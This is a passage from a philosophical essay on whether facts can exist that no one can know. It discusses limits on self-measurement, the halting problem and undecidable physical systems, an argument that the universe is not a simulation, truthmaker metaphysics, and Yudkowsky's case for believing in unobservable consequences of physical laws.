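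A larger notebook would not help. If it has *n* possible states and the lamp has *m*, the room has *n* × *m*, so each state of the notebook still matches *m* states of the room. When the numbers are infinite, counting alone is not enough, but the result still holds if two states of the room can differ only in the lamp. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) contains the theorem in this general form and an argument against what Breuer went on to conclude about quantum measurement.

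People do find out whether lamps are on, and Breuer's theorem does not prevent it. If the observer reliably looks up and writes down what she sees, the room will normally be in one of only two states, with the lamp on and "on" in the notebook, or with the lamp off and "off" in the notebook. She can then infer the lamp's state from the word, given an assumption about how the word got there. She cannot check that assumption from the present state of the notebook alone, because the word "on" would look the same if the bulb had just failed.

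The limit is again relative to an observer. A visitor with a notebook of her own could tell apart the two states of the room that the first observer confuses. The theorem then applies to the larger system made up of the room and the visitor, so the visitor will confuse some states of that system.

Measuring a system can also destroy the evidence of its earlier state. The physicist Svozil's *Undecidability everywhere?* describes a game, based on work by Edward Moore, in which one player secretly chooses the starting state of a sealed box and the other has to discover it by pressing buttons and reading a display. In a simple version, the box has three states. Button A makes the display show 1 if the box is in state 1 and 0 otherwise, and button B does the same for state 2. Either button then sends the box to state 1. If the box started in state 3, pressing A first reveals only that it started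 in 2 or 3, and pressing B first reveals only that it started in 1 or 3. Because the box is now in state 1 regardless of where it started, the second player can learn nothing more about its starting state from further presses, even though she knows every rule by which the box works. The box still had a starting state, because the first player chose it.

### A deterministic world with a built-in limit

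The box's rules were invented to frustrate the player, but Fankhauser, Gonda and De les Coves (2024), in *Epistemic Horizons From Deterministic Laws*, obtained a similar limit from laws that resemble those of ordinary mechanics. In their invented world, which they call "nomic toy theory", every system has positions and momenta with definite values at all times, and the laws are deterministic and reversible.

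The agents in this world are physical systems of the same kind as the things they study. An agent has a pointer, and whatever it knows depends on the pointer's position. It has no direct access to the pointer's momentum. To measure something, the agent sets the pointer to a known position and lets the pointer interact with the object. The agent has learned a quantity if its value before the interaction can be worked out from the pointer's final position, whatever the pointer's momentum was.

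Suppose an object has position *q* and momentum *p*, and a pointer starts at 0 with momentum P. Measuring the object's position moves the pointer to *q*, but it also changes the object's momentum from *p* to *p* − P. Measuring its momentum moves the pointer to *p*, but it changes the object's position from *q* to *q* + P. The agent can't correct for the disturbance because it doesn't know P.

An agent might try using two pointers, one after the other. In the table below, the first pointer has momentum 4 and the second has momentum 2, and the agent knows neither number.

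| Stage | Object's position | Object's momentum | First pointer | Second pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| After the first pointer measures momentum | 7 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| After the second pointer measures position | 7 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

The pointers end at 5 and 7, so the agent can work out that the object had position 7 and momentum 5 at the middle stage. By then, the second measurement has already changed the momentum to 3. The agent also cannot work out the original position, because it doesn't know the 4. So it knows the object's complete state at the middle stage, but not the original state it set out to measure or the present one.

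Measuring the first pointer's momentum in advance requires a third pointer, which shifts that first pointer's starting position by an unknown amount and spoils the first pointer's reading. A fourth pointer could measure the third's momentum, but it would spoil the third's reading in the same way, and so on without end.

In their main theorem, Fankhauser and colleagues prove that an agent can jointly measure a set of quantities of the form *aq* + *bp* if and only if the Poisson bracket of every pair is zero. The Poisson bracket of *aq* + *bp* and *cq* + *dp* is *ad* − *bc*, which equals 1 for position (*q*) and momentum (*p*). An agent can therefore measure position, momentum, or a single combination such as *q* + *p* exactly, but cannot measure position and momentum together. The physicist Robert Spekkens had assumed this same restriction in an earlier toy model to imitate features of quantum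 mechanics.

The result depends on what the agents can access and what they know at the start. Fankhauser and colleagues say that an agent with direct access to its own momentum could learn everything about an object. They also assume that the agent starts out knowing nothing about the object, reasoning that any such knowledge must have come from a physical interaction. They argue that the same limit holds in classical mechanics if agents can read only their pointers, and that the usual claim of unlimited precision assumes someone already knows the apparatus's momentum.

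### Whether the definite values are an artefact

In all these proofs the unknown quantity has a value. Wolpert's quantities are functions on U, so each has exactly one value in every history. Device 1 fails on lamp B because, in history *a*, it answers yes and the lamp is off. That answer could not be wrong if the lamp B column were empty. Breuer's observer confuses two states of a system, which she could not do unless they were different. The position the toy agent fails to learn was 3. The theorems assume that there is a fact the device or observer cannot know, so they cannot show that there is no such fact.

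A sceptic can reply that the values are there only because the modeller wrote them in, and a proof does not support its own assumptions. The modeller sees a value in every row by looking at the whole table from outside, which nobody inside the world can do. On this view, the definite values may be an artefact of the mathematics, like the lines of longitude on a globe.

Wolpert considers a similar idea, that only the combinations of set-ups, answers and values are physically real, and the histories *u* are a convenient way of organising them. Devices could not detect the replacement of U with a different set that produced the same combinations. But this gives the sceptic less than he needs, because applying it to the four-history table removes the column of history names and keeps the columns for the lamps.

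The reply is right that nobody should cite these theorems as evidence that unknowable facts exist. Calling a value an artefact is also more plausible in some cases than in others. The quantity a Wolpert device cannot correctly infer is its own answer, which anyone can read off the display, and the box in Svozil's game had a starting state because a player put it there. The toy object's original position is a better candidate for an artefact. No agent in that world can learn it together with the momentum, and agents could make all their predictions using only the partial descriptions available to them. Fankhauser and colleagues leave open whether such agents would be justified in believing in states visible only from outside.

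But even if every one of these values is an artefact, "there is no fact" does not follow from "nobody can know". One coherent situation in which the premise is true and the conclusion false is enough to show this, and the situation need not be actual. In the toy world no agent can learn an object's position and momentum together, yet the object has both. So anyone who thinks one of the values is missing needs a reason beyond the limit on the agents. Quantum mechanics may supply such reasons, since experiments restrict which hidden values could lie behind its limits.

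The sceptic can now only deny that the toy world is coherent, by arguing that it makes no sense even to suppose that an object has a value nobody inside its world could learn. This is a stronger form of the knowability principle, and none of these theorems supports it.

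## Physical systems whose long-run behaviour cannot be computed

The toy agents failed because they could not gather enough information. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that some questions about the future cannot be answered by any general method, even with complete information. No procedure can work out, for every machine, whether it will ever stop, even if we know the machine's exact present state and every rule it follows, and never disturb it.

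### The halting problem

A computer program given some input either eventually stops or runs forever. The halting problem is to determine which, for any program and any input. Many cases are easy, such as a program that prints "hello" and ends, or one whose only instruction is to repeat itself. But Turing showed that no single algorithm gives the right answer for every program and input.

Svozil's *Physical Unknowables* gives a short version of the proof. Suppose someone offers a program H that is supposed to solve the halting problem. Given the text of a program and an input, H outputs "halts" or "runs for ever". Anyone can then use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program *p*, D runs H to find out what *p* would do with its own text as input, and then does the opposite. It loops for ever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". When D runs on its own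 text, it does the opposite of what H outputs about it, so H is wrong. If H never produces an answer, it has also failed.

D is a contrary switch that computes the forecast for itself, as in Gijsbers's version of the paradox. But D is guaranteed to falsify only H's forecast, and another program may correctly predict what D does. For example, if H always outputs "runs for ever", D stops when given its own text, and anyone can see that it will.

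"Undecidable" therefore applies to a family of questions, not to a single one. For any one program and input, one of two very short programs gives the correct answer, either the one that always prints "halts" or the one that always prints "runs for ever". We may not know which, but that is ordinary ignorance rather than undecidability. Any finite list of cases is also decidable, since a program could contain the list of answers.

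If a program halts, running it long enough will show that it does, but a program still running after a year may still halt later. Svozil points out that among programs of a given length, those that halt have a longest running time, and anyone who knew this time could settle every case of that length by waiting slightly longer. No algorithm can therefore compute the longest time from the length, and this time eventually exceeds every function an algorithm can compute. People have still found it for some very small machines. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that if a Turing machine with two symbols and five internal states starts on a blank tape and has not stopped after 47,176,870 steps, it never will.

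We can often prove that a program never halts, for example when it only repeats the same step. But for any system that proves only truths, some program runs for ever and the system cannot prove it, though a stronger system might. If a system could prove it for every program that never halts, we could run any program while listing the system's proofs one by one, and eventually either the program would halt or we would find a proof that it never halts. That would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

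### Particles, materials and fluids that compute

If a computer can be built out of a physical system, no general method can predict the system's long-run behaviour. Such a method could be used to determine whether any program run on that computer eventually halts, and Turing proved that no general method can do this. An ordinary laptop would qualify if it had unlimited memory and time. More surprisingly, so do some systems that look nothing like computers.

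Cristopher Moore's *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems* (1990) describes a single moving particle whose long-run behaviour cannot be computed. Turing's idealised computer has a tape of digits, a head that reads one digit at a time, and a finite table of rules for what to write, which way to move and which internal state to enter. Two numbers can encode the whole tape. After the decimal point, *x* lists the digit under the head and everything to its right, and *y* lists the digits to its left, reading outwards. If *x* = 0.371 and *y* = 0.52, the head is on the 3. The rule "on a 3, write 8 and move right" changes *x* to 10*x* − 3 = 0.71 and *y* to (*y* + 8)/10 = 0.852.

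Each step of the computer therefore moves a point (*x*, *y*) in a square by stretching in one direction and squeezing in the other. The rule for each step depends only on which strip of the square contains the point, and several squares side by side can represent the computer's internal states. Moore showed that suitable forces on a particle moving in three dimensions can make it reproduce this sequence of points. The particle enters a certain region if and only if the computer halts, so it is undecidable whether a particle released from a given exact starting point will ever enter that region.

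Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf found a similar result for quantum materials in *Undecidability of the spectral gap* (2015). The spectral gap is the difference in energy between a material's lowest-energy state and the next state up. A material is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed amount however large the sample grows, and gapless if the energies above the lowest one form a continuous range. The paper describes a family of two-dimensional materials, one for each whole number *n*, and encodes the halting problem in it, so no algorithm can decide for every *n* whether the material has a gap. *Undecidability of the spectral gap in rotationally symmetric Hamiltonians* (2024) extends the result to materials whose forces look the same after a quarter turn.

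Johannes Bausch, Cubitt, Angelo Lucia and Perez-Garcia later extended the result to one-dimensional chains of particles. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) explains how the construction works.

1. The forces between neighbours make the lowest-energy state of a stretch of chain record a run of a universal computer, one that can imitate any other, on input *n*. The energy depends slightly on whether the run halts.
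2. For a run of *T* steps the difference in energy is only about 1/*T*², which would vanish in a long chain. Further forces therefore favour special markers that divide the chain into segments. If the run halts, the best arrangement has many segments, each just long enough to contain the whole run, and the small differences add up. If it never halts, one segment covers the entire chain.
3. A final set of forces links the result to two simple materials, one gapped and one gapless, so that the computation selects which of them the chain resembles.

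The chain is gapless if the computer halts on *n*, and otherwise has a gap of at least 1 in the model's units.

Both results concern longer and longer finite samples, whose gap can depend on what happens at their ends. Xu, Schötz and colleagues (2026), in *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below*, proved that the question is still undecidable for an infinite chain considered apart from any ends. They also gave an algorithm for computing upper bounds on the gap that never rise and converge to its true value. In their family of chains the gap is either zero or at least 4. If it is zero, the upper bound eventually drops below 4 and proves it, just as running a program that halts for long enough confirms that it halts. If there is a gap, the bound stays at 4 or more forever, and no general method can distinguish this from a bound that is falling slowly.

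In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow of a frictionless fluid, on a three-dimensional sphere, that can carry out any computation. In 2025 Søren Dyhr, Ángel González-Prieto, Miranda and Peralta-Salas did the same for fluids with viscosity, in certain curved three-dimensional spaces. In each case no algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether a particle of fluid that starts there will ever enter a particular region.

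| System | What varies within the family | Undecidable question | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer program | The program and its input | Will it ever halt? | Unlimited memory and time |
| Moore's particle | The starting point | Will it ever enter a given region? | An exact starting point and unlimited time |
| Quantum materials | The forces between neighbouring particles | Does a gap remain as the sample grows without limit? | Exact forces and unlimited size |
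| Infinite quantum chain | The forces between neighbouring particles | Does the chain have a gap, apart from effects at its ends? | Exact forces and infinite length |
| Steady fluid flow | Where a speck of fluid starts | Will it ever enter a given region? | An exact starting point, unlimited time and a specially chosen space |

### How much depends on infinity and exactness

These results depend heavily on the assumptions in the last column. Moore's particle amplifies small errors, as did the lamp that multiplied its number by ten every hour. An error in the tenth decimal of *x* reaches the head after nine moves to the right, and from then on the particle may be carrying out a different computation. According to *Goedel and Physics*, a physical problem can be undecidable on paper even when nobody could create the precise conditions it requires.

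Castilla-Castellano and Lucia showed that the one-dimensional result is fragile. They added an energy penalty ε, however small, to each marker between segments. The energy saved by placing markers shrinks extremely fast as the segments get longer, so any fixed penalty outweighs it for all but fairly short segments. This gives a critical length, the same for every *n*, and calculating the lowest energies of chains up to that length settles whether the material has a gap, so the problem becomes decidable for the whole family. They proved this for one kind of disturbance, and Bausch and colleagues had argued that certain other small changes leave the result intact. But there is no reason to expect a real material to have exactly the forces the result requires.

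No sample of matter is infinite. *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions the objection that a computer can in principle calculate everything about a finite quantum system of this kind, which would make the undecidability claim meaningless. The claim still has meaning, because physicists rely on the infinite limit to describe large samples, and small samples can mislead them. Xu and colleagues mention a magnet whose atoms form a pattern of triangles and hexagons. Large simulations in 2011 gave strong evidence of an energy gap, simulations in 2017 found signs that there was none, and the question is still open. The objection is partly right, though, because a theorem about an infinite chain does not identify any unknowable fact about a piece of metal.

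The halting problem is also decidable for finite machines. A computer with 300 bits of memory and no outside input has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, so it either halts within that many steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats itself for ever. Nobody could wait for that many steps, about 10⁹⁰, but this is only a practical obstacle.

Suppose we wire the lamp to a computer so that it comes on when a certain program halts. The halting problem doesn't prevent us from computing whether the lamp will be on at noon tomorrow, even if the computer has unlimited memory, because the computer will have carried out a definite number of steps by then and we can simulate them. Svozil makes the same point about bodies moving under gravity. It may be possible to calculate where they are at any given time, although no algorithm answers every question about what they will *ever* do. The candidate for an unknowable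 fact is therefore that the lamp *never* comes on.

### Whether "it never enters the region" is a fact

If Moore's particle has an exact starting point and unlimited time, there is a simple argument that whether it ever enters the region is a fact. The laws and the starting point settle whether the particle is in the region at each step. Either it is there at some step, or it is there at none and so never enters. The answer depends only on what happens at the individual steps, so once all of them are settled, nothing seems to be left open.

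Finitists, who deny that there are completed infinite collections, object to treating the endless run as a finished whole. Constructivists, who hold that a mathematical claim is true only if someone could in principle construct a proof of it, object to the claim that the program halts "either at some step or at none". We could find out which by checking every step if there were only a thousand, but we cannot check every step of an endless run, and Turing showed that no general method can settle the question for every program. What holds for each member of a series may not hold for the whole, since every step in an endless run comes after finitely many others, yet the run is infinite. The earlier remark that either "halts" or "runs for ever" must be the right answer for any given program also relied on the disputed inference.

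The constructivist's objection is coherent, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about whether the particle enters the region. In constructive logic, denying that the particle enters at some step amounts to asserting that it never enters. The constructivist therefore cannot deny both that it enters and that it never does without contradicting himself. He can only decline to assert that one or the other holds. The argument about the lamp needed a stronger conclusion, since it was supposed to show that neither state obtains.

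Finding a case is also difficult. Suppose somebody proves that no observation or proof could ever settle whether a particular particle enters the region. If the particle did enter, watching it would settle the question. The proof would therefore show that the particle never enters, which also settles the question. There may be particles that never enter the region although nobody could ever establish this, but nobody could prove that any particular particle is one of them. People can show that a given theory does not prove that some particle stays out, but that is a limit of the theory.

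A strict finitist can go further and say that "never" has no meaning when applied to an endless run. But he can then no longer cite undecidability. If every run ends within a known number of steps, simulating the particle for that many steps answers the question for every starting point. His case against the fact would have to rest on his view of infinity, which does not depend on Turing's theorem.

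### From unpredictable to indeterministic

Svozil comes close to inferring that the future is open from the fact that we cannot know it. He argues from Turing's theorem that nobody can foresee some of what such a system will do, and calls those events "thus provable indeterministic". Taken literally, this contradicts his own proof, which applies to a system that follows a strict rule, since otherwise the system could not compute reliably. A proof that assumes determinism can refute it only by deriving a contradiction from it, and this one does not.

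The sentence seems to be a slip, or else Svozil is using "indeterministic" to mean "unpredictable". He then writes that people should distinguish clearly between determinism and predictability, and a little later that any nontrivial proof of unpredictability *requires* determinism. He also holds that nobody can prove physical indeterminism, because nobody can check a process against all possible laws and find that none applies. In his earlier essay, he considers systems in which every effect has a cause, although observers inside the system may be unable to know the cause.

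*Goedel and Physics* takes a similar view, that the undecidable examples from physics show there is a calculation we cannot perform but reveal nothing fundamental about the laws of nature.

### Whether the universe could be a simulation

The simulation hypothesis is the thesis that we live in a computer simulation. Chalmers argues in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* that we cannot rule it out. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue on logical grounds in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* that our universe is "definitely not a simulation".

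1. If physics were wholly algorithmic, its final theory would be a consistent formal system, with a list of axioms that a computer could generate, and it would be able to express arithmetic.
2. By Gödel's theorem, any such system leaves some true statements unproved.
3. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. A simulation, being an algorithm, can reproduce only the truths that the system can prove.
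5. So a simulation would leave out some physical facts, and our universe cannot be one.

To supply the missing truths, they add to physics a "truth predicate" that no algorithm can generate, which they describe as "non-algorithmic understanding".

Unlike Prigogine, Faizal and colleagues do not deny that there are facts beyond the reach of our methods. They say that the unprovable truths have reasons, although the reasons are not finite proofs. In a 2026 reply to a comment, they repeat that these truths hold in nature whether or not anyone recognises them. They move from a limit on proof to a different claim, that the world contains something no computer could reproduce.

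Premise 4 is the weak point. In *Provability vs. Execution*, a short comment written as a personal project, Redden (2025) objects that it confuses proving things about a process with running it. His example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. People can build a universal computer inside the game, so no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. Yet a basic computer can easily run the game, because computing the grid's next state never requires an answer to that question. If a pattern will never settle, that is true of the pattern on the screen, even if it cannot be proved in the theory the programmer uses.

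So premise 4 requires that, if a world runs by an algorithm, the theory stating that algorithm can prove every truth about the world. This is a version of the knowability principle with "provable in this theory" in place of "knowable", and Gödel's theorem, which the argument itself relies on, gives strong reason to reject it. Redden says that to exclude a simulation, one would have to show that nature solves some undecidable problem in getting from one state to the next. He adds that nobody has shown any such process to be physically possible, and cites the Church–Turing thesis, that anything computable is computable by a Turing machine, as the reason. The thesis gives only limited support here, because whether physical processes obey it is part of what is in dispute. But the burden of proof is on those who say that nature does more than a computer can.

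Premise 3 has some support from the spectral-gap results, which turn unprovable statements into statements about idealised materials. The black-hole argument adds none, because it relies on a misreading of a theorem by Gregory Chaitin about complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. The theorem says that a theory cannot prove, of any particular text, that its complexity is above a certain limit. Faizal and colleagues take it to mean that a theory can neither prove nor disprove any sentence above a certain complexity, and so argue that a black hole's microscopic states may lie beyond any algorithm. But any theory of arithmetic can immediately prove that a million-digit number without any pattern equals itself, although that sentence is very complex.

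Faizal and colleagues also treat incompleteness unevenly. They take singularities, such as those at the centres of black holes, where the equations of general relativity break down, to show that a description has failed, not physics. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (Romero 2026) defends this reading in detail, arguing that the theorems about singularities reveal defects in models of spacetime, not objects in the world. But when a formal theory is incomplete in Gödel's sense, Faizal and colleagues read the gap as a feature of reality.

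Two comments in the journal that published the argument accept its conclusion. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, mainly asks for clarification that the non-algorithmic understanding belongs to nature and not to human minds, and suggests that this understanding resembles consciousness. *Discussion on Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* agrees that the universe is not a simulation but recommends giving up hope of a complete theory. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026), from Against Professional Philosophy, is hostile to the argument and objects that anyone who locates the ultimate description in non-algorithmic understanding has stopped doing physics.

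In their reply to Khan, Faizal and colleagues argue that either a sound theory of everything that includes non-algorithmic truths captures reality, or reality is inconsistent, which they reasonably dismiss. They leave out a third possibility, which the Game of Life illustrates. A world can follow a computable rule without any inconsistency, even though no single theory proves everything that is true of it.

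## The argument that facts are physical states of affairs

People who believe in unknowable facts reason about lamps, particles and galaxies the same way Redden reasons about patterns in the Game of Life.

1. A physical fact is some system's having a certain state at a certain place and time.
2. The system's having that state does not consist, even partly, in anyone's ability to know about it.
3. Results about unknowability concern the abilities of knowers.
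4. So these results do not show that the system lacks the state.

According to premise 2, people's ability to discover a physical fact is not part of what that fact consists in. A banknote's being money consists partly in people's readiness to accept it, so a note that nobody would ever accept is only paper. A lamp's being on, by contrast, consists in a current heating its filament.

The conclusion is only that if nobody can know about a particular lamp, that alone is not a sufficient reason to think there is no fact about it. There could be other reasons to think so.

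### Russell, Wittgenstein and Armstrong

*The Philosophy of Logical Atomism*, a series of lectures Russell gave in 1918, begins with what he called a truism, that there are facts and that our opinions about them make no difference to what they are. By a fact he meant the kind of thing that makes a statement true or false. The fact that makes "It is raining" true or false is the condition of the weather. Socrates is not a fact, because a man by himself makes neither "Socrates is alive" nor "Socrates is dead" true. The fact that he died makes the first false and the second true.

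Russell credited part of this to his former pupil Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) opens with the claim that the world is the totality of facts, not of things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, all the states of affairs in the *Tractatus* together make up what is possible, and those that obtain make up the actual world. A list of things would leave out how the things are arranged. "A lamp, a table, a floor" fits both a room with the lamp on the table and a room with the lamp on the floor.

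David Armstrong built a metaphysics on this idea in *A World of States of Affairs* (1997). He argued that a truth needs a truthmaker, something in the world that makes it true. The lamp alone cannot make "the lamp is on" true, because the same lamp would exist if it were off. The lamp and the property of being lit are not enough either, because both could exist if this lamp were off and another were lit. The truthmaker has to be this lamp's having that property.

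Armstrong also believed that only the world of space and time exists. *Naturalism*, a chapter on his philosophy, treats this as separate from his belief in states of affairs, and premise 1 doesn't depend on it. Someone who thinks that arithmetic contains non-physical facts can still accept the premise for physical facts. The argument doesn't require Armstrong's account of facts either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Facts* (2007) lists a rival view, that a fact is just a true proposition. People who hold that view can state the argument in terms of the lamp's condition, which makes the proposition true.

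This tradition supports premise 2 less than it may seem to. Russell's truism is that facts do not depend on what we *think*, whereas premise 2 is that they do not depend on what anyone *could know*. A verificationist can accept the truism and still reject premise 2. He can agree that thinking a lamp is on does not make it so, but hold that it makes no sense to call the lamp on unless somebody could in principle detect that it is.

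### Absences, totals and minds

Premise 1 fits the fact that a lamp is glowing better than it fits some other facts. The fact that a lamp is off is easy to locate in its cold filament. The fact that there is no lamp in the cellar is harder, because there is no lamp to be in any state. One reply is that the cellar is in a state, with air or coal filling every part of it. Russell was inclined to accept negative facts as a distinct kind, and he recalled that his argument for them at Harvard "nearly produced a riot".

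General facts are more troublesome. Russell says that a record of every particular fact in the universe would still be incomplete until you added that these were all the particular facts. Armstrong called the missing item a totality state of affairs. It is higher-order in the sense that it has other states of affairs as constituents, but Armstrong's chapter *Totality states of affairs* denies that anything of this sort exists outside space and time. The thesis *Truth Basis and Dependence* argues that we can do without such higher-order states.

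This matters here because some of the disputed facts are general. If Moore's particle never enters its region, that is a fact about all its steps together, not a state it has at any one step. Premise 1 therefore has to cover totals as well as single states. This doesn't undermine premise 2, since people's abilities are no more part of a total than of its items. Totals may be especially hard to know, though. Someone who looks into every room of a house will not find, in any of them, the fact that there are no more rooms. Ismael's observer has the same problem, because she can never learn that her list of past events is complete.

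Facts about knowledge raise a different problem for Premise 2. Ann's ability to find out whether the lamp is on may be a physical fact, made up of the state of her brain and her surroundings. Premise 2 is false of this fact, because the fact consists only in an ability to know. Russell allowed for exceptions when he wrote that our thoughts do not create facts "except in special cases". Premise 2 must be limited to facts that are not about what people can know. It may need further exceptions, such as a decision that depends on a forecast of that decision, but it does not need one for a lamp in an empty room.

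Someone may also object that "state" means nothing apart from a theory. In Newtonian mechanics, the state of a gas is the position and velocity of every particle, while in thermodynamics it is a short list of quantities such as temperature and pressure.

Part of this objection is harmless, because a thing can be in a state before any theory supplies the words for it. In *The Reach of Ignorance*, Rescher (2009) gives the example that Caesar could not have known his sword contained tungsten, because nobody yet had the concept, but the tungsten was in the sword. Describing a state in different words does not change it either. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Marilyn Monroe's being an actress and Norma Jean Baker's being an actress are the same state of affairs, although someone who does not know that they were the same woman may believe one description and doubt the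 other.

But a theory can also supply words for something that does not exist. Newton believed that every object is either moving or at rest in space itself, though he knew that experiments inside a steadily moving ship would give the same results as on a ship at rest. Physicists now hold that there is no fact about whether a lamp is at absolute rest. Their reason is not only that we cannot detect absolute rest, but that the laws of motion work just as well without it, so nothing the laws explain gives a reason to believe in it. This argument adds a premise about economy in theories, which is a better premise than the knowability principle. Premise 1 therefore explains what it is for a system to have a state, but not which quantities systems really have, a question that quantum mechanics makes pressing.

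### A past without traces

Rescher gives several examples of lost facts. Nobody photographed yesterday's clouds, nobody knows what Caesar had for breakfast on the day of his murder, and past sand dunes have left no mark on today's desert. He does not count the clouds or the breakfast as unknowable in principle, since somebody could have photographed the clouds and evidence about the breakfast might still turn up. But suppose the only record of the breakfast was a letter, and a servant burned it and scattered the ashes. If Caesar's having eaten bread consisted partly in people's *present* ability to learn of it, then the servant changed what Caesar had eaten by burning the letter.

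An opponent of premise 2 will reply that someone only needs to have been able to know the fact at some time, and Caesar knew what he was eating. But some events have no witnesses. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers the claim that particles at the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on 22 March 2003. Nobody will ever be able to test this claim, but he thinks it is meaningful and false.

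The opponent can instead say that an observer with suitable instruments *would have* found hot gas at the centre of the Sun and no cake. That is surely true, but it is true because hot gas was there. The state explains what an observer would have found, so it cannot consist in what an observer would have found. This is a better reason for premise 2 than Russell's truism. The opponent may reply that "hot gas was there" and "an observer would have found hot gas" mean the same thing, but then he has no explanation of why the second is true of a place where nobody has ever been.

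It is also hard to be sure that any event leaves no trace. If the laws fix the past as well as the future, the complete present state of the world, down to each molecule that the breakfast disturbed, implies what Caesar ate. Nobody could gather that information or do the calculation. But an event disappears completely only if the laws allow different pasts to lead to exactly the same present, as the rules did in the sealed box that Svozil described.

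One of Rescher's examples is less convincing. A new speed limit saves lives, and nobody can tell whose. He concludes that there are particular people the limit saved, though it is impossible to know who they are. But "the limit saved Ann" means that she would have died without it, and that isn't a state Ann was in at any place or time. If accidents depend partly on chance, there may be no truth about what would have happened to her. We can know that the limit makes deaths less frequent even if there are no particular people it saved.

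### A coin beyond the horizon

The expansion of the universe is speeding up, so we will never see anything that happens beyond a certain distance from us. The space in between grows too quickly for light from there to reach us. *The Long-Term Future of Extragalactic Astronomy* compares this boundary, the cosmic event horizon, to the edge of a black hole. Raleigh notes that we might still know general truths about events that distant, though nothing specific.

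In an online debate about probability, one participant imagined a coin-tossing machine sent deep into intergalactic space. After a few billion years it passes permanently out of reach and then tosses its coin, so nobody here can know anything about the result. We could say that the coin shows either heads or tails and we don't know which. The participant suggested saying instead that the coin is in a superposition, a quantum state that is not definitely either. Both descriptions lead us to expect exactly the same observations, but the participant preferred the second because using the first means claiming more about reality than anyone can know.

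The participant disputed the view that uncertainty is a feature of our picture of the world (the map) and not of the world itself (the territory). They agreed that *not knowing* something belongs to the map, but held that when *no possible map* could contain the answer, that is a feature of the territory.

This proposal runs into trouble because a passenger on the machine could look at the coin. If the result is definite whenever somebody can know it, then it is definite even if we can't know it. If it is definite only when *we* can know it, the passenger is looking at a coin that shows neither side. The Earth is also beyond the passenger's horizon, so by the same reasoning the lamps on our desks no longer have definite states.

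"Superposition" is also the wrong word for not knowing which side of a coin is up. According to quantum theory, sufficiently delicate experiments at the coin's location would give different results for a coin in a superposition and a coin with an unknown side up, and the coin's distance from Earth makes no difference. On some interpretations every toss does end in a superposition, but those interpretations apply equally to coins on Earth.

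The remark about maps does show that premise 3 needs care. The speed of light and the expansion of space are features of the world, so a result about horizons is not only about knowers. It also concerns the space between a knower and a coin, though not the coin itself. The premise holds if we take it to cover the physical connections between knowers and a system as well as the knowers themselves.

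Some impossibility results, however, establish that something is unknowable by showing that it doesn't exist. Nobody can know the largest prime number, for example, because there isn't one. So before applying premise 3, one has to check how a result was proved. None of the proofs by Wolpert, Breuer and Turing works by showing that a state is missing, but some theorems about hidden quantum values may be more like the theorem about primes.

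### Why believe in what nobody can check

So far the argument has answered one bad objection, but it has given no reason to think that the coin landed on one side. Yudkowsky (2008) offers one in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. He imagines sending a photon, a particle of light, into one of the great voids between clusters of galaxies, where the expansion of space will eventually put it beyond any possible contact with him. He argues against believing that it vanishes at that moment, because this would break the law of conservation of energy, among others, and the photon would have to "know" when to disappear.

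To keep this from justifying belief in whatever invisible things one likes, Yudkowsky applies a version of Occam's razor, the rule that we should not assume more than we need. He measures a theory's complexity by the length of the shortest message that states it. A theory that takes 100 bits to write down is one of about 2¹⁰⁰ of that length, so picking it out takes roughly 100 bits of evidence. Additional galaxies that obey the same equations do not lengthen the message, but a rule that photons vanish once they are out of reach does, and no observation supports that rule.

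The evidence supports certain laws, and those laws imply that the distant photon continues to exist, so belief in the photon is not an extra belief. Yudkowsky calls this belief in the *implied* invisible. An example of belief in the *additional* invisible would be believing that the photon has since hit a speck of dust, when nothing in the laws or the evidence implies that it has.

Our physics, as we use it for coins on Earth, implies that the coin landed on one side or the other, so we should believe that it did. Our physics does not imply which side, so a belief in heads would be an additional invisible. We should still think the chances of heads are even, as we did before the toss. Absolute rest was also an additional invisible, because the laws of motion do not imply it.

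Yudkowsky adds a practical case in which people launch a ship towards a distant cluster of galaxies to found a colony that will never be able to send a message back. Whether this is worth doing for the colonists' sake depends on whether they will still exist after they pass out of reach.

An empiricist, who ties belief closely to experience, has several replies, and commenters on Yudkowsky's essay made most of them. One wrote that a person who believes that nothing exists beyond what he can affect or be affected by expects exactly the same experiences as Yudkowsky does, so there is no point in arguing. Another objected to the appeal to conservation of energy, arguing that people adopted the law because energy was conserved whenever they checked, and that if things vanished beyond the horizon, the law would be wrong there. He added that existence is a relation between things, so the photon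 can stop existing relative to Yudkowsky without anything happening to it. A third objected to how Yudkowsky measures simplicity, because a program that predicts what particles will do needs their positions as well as the laws. Yudkowsky had already granted that the positions count when the predictions depend on them, and the position of a photon that will never come back doesn't affect any of our predictions.

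The objection about conservation is partly fair, since nobody has checked the law beyond the horizon. But nobody has checked it in most of the places and times where people rely on it, including the future. A law that held only within Yudkowsky's reach would also have to be centred on him, and two people in different galaxies would have to believe in different laws. As for existence as a relation, "can affect Yudkowsky" already describes that relation. If we call it "existing relative to Yudkowsky", the photon is still there for anyone in its path.

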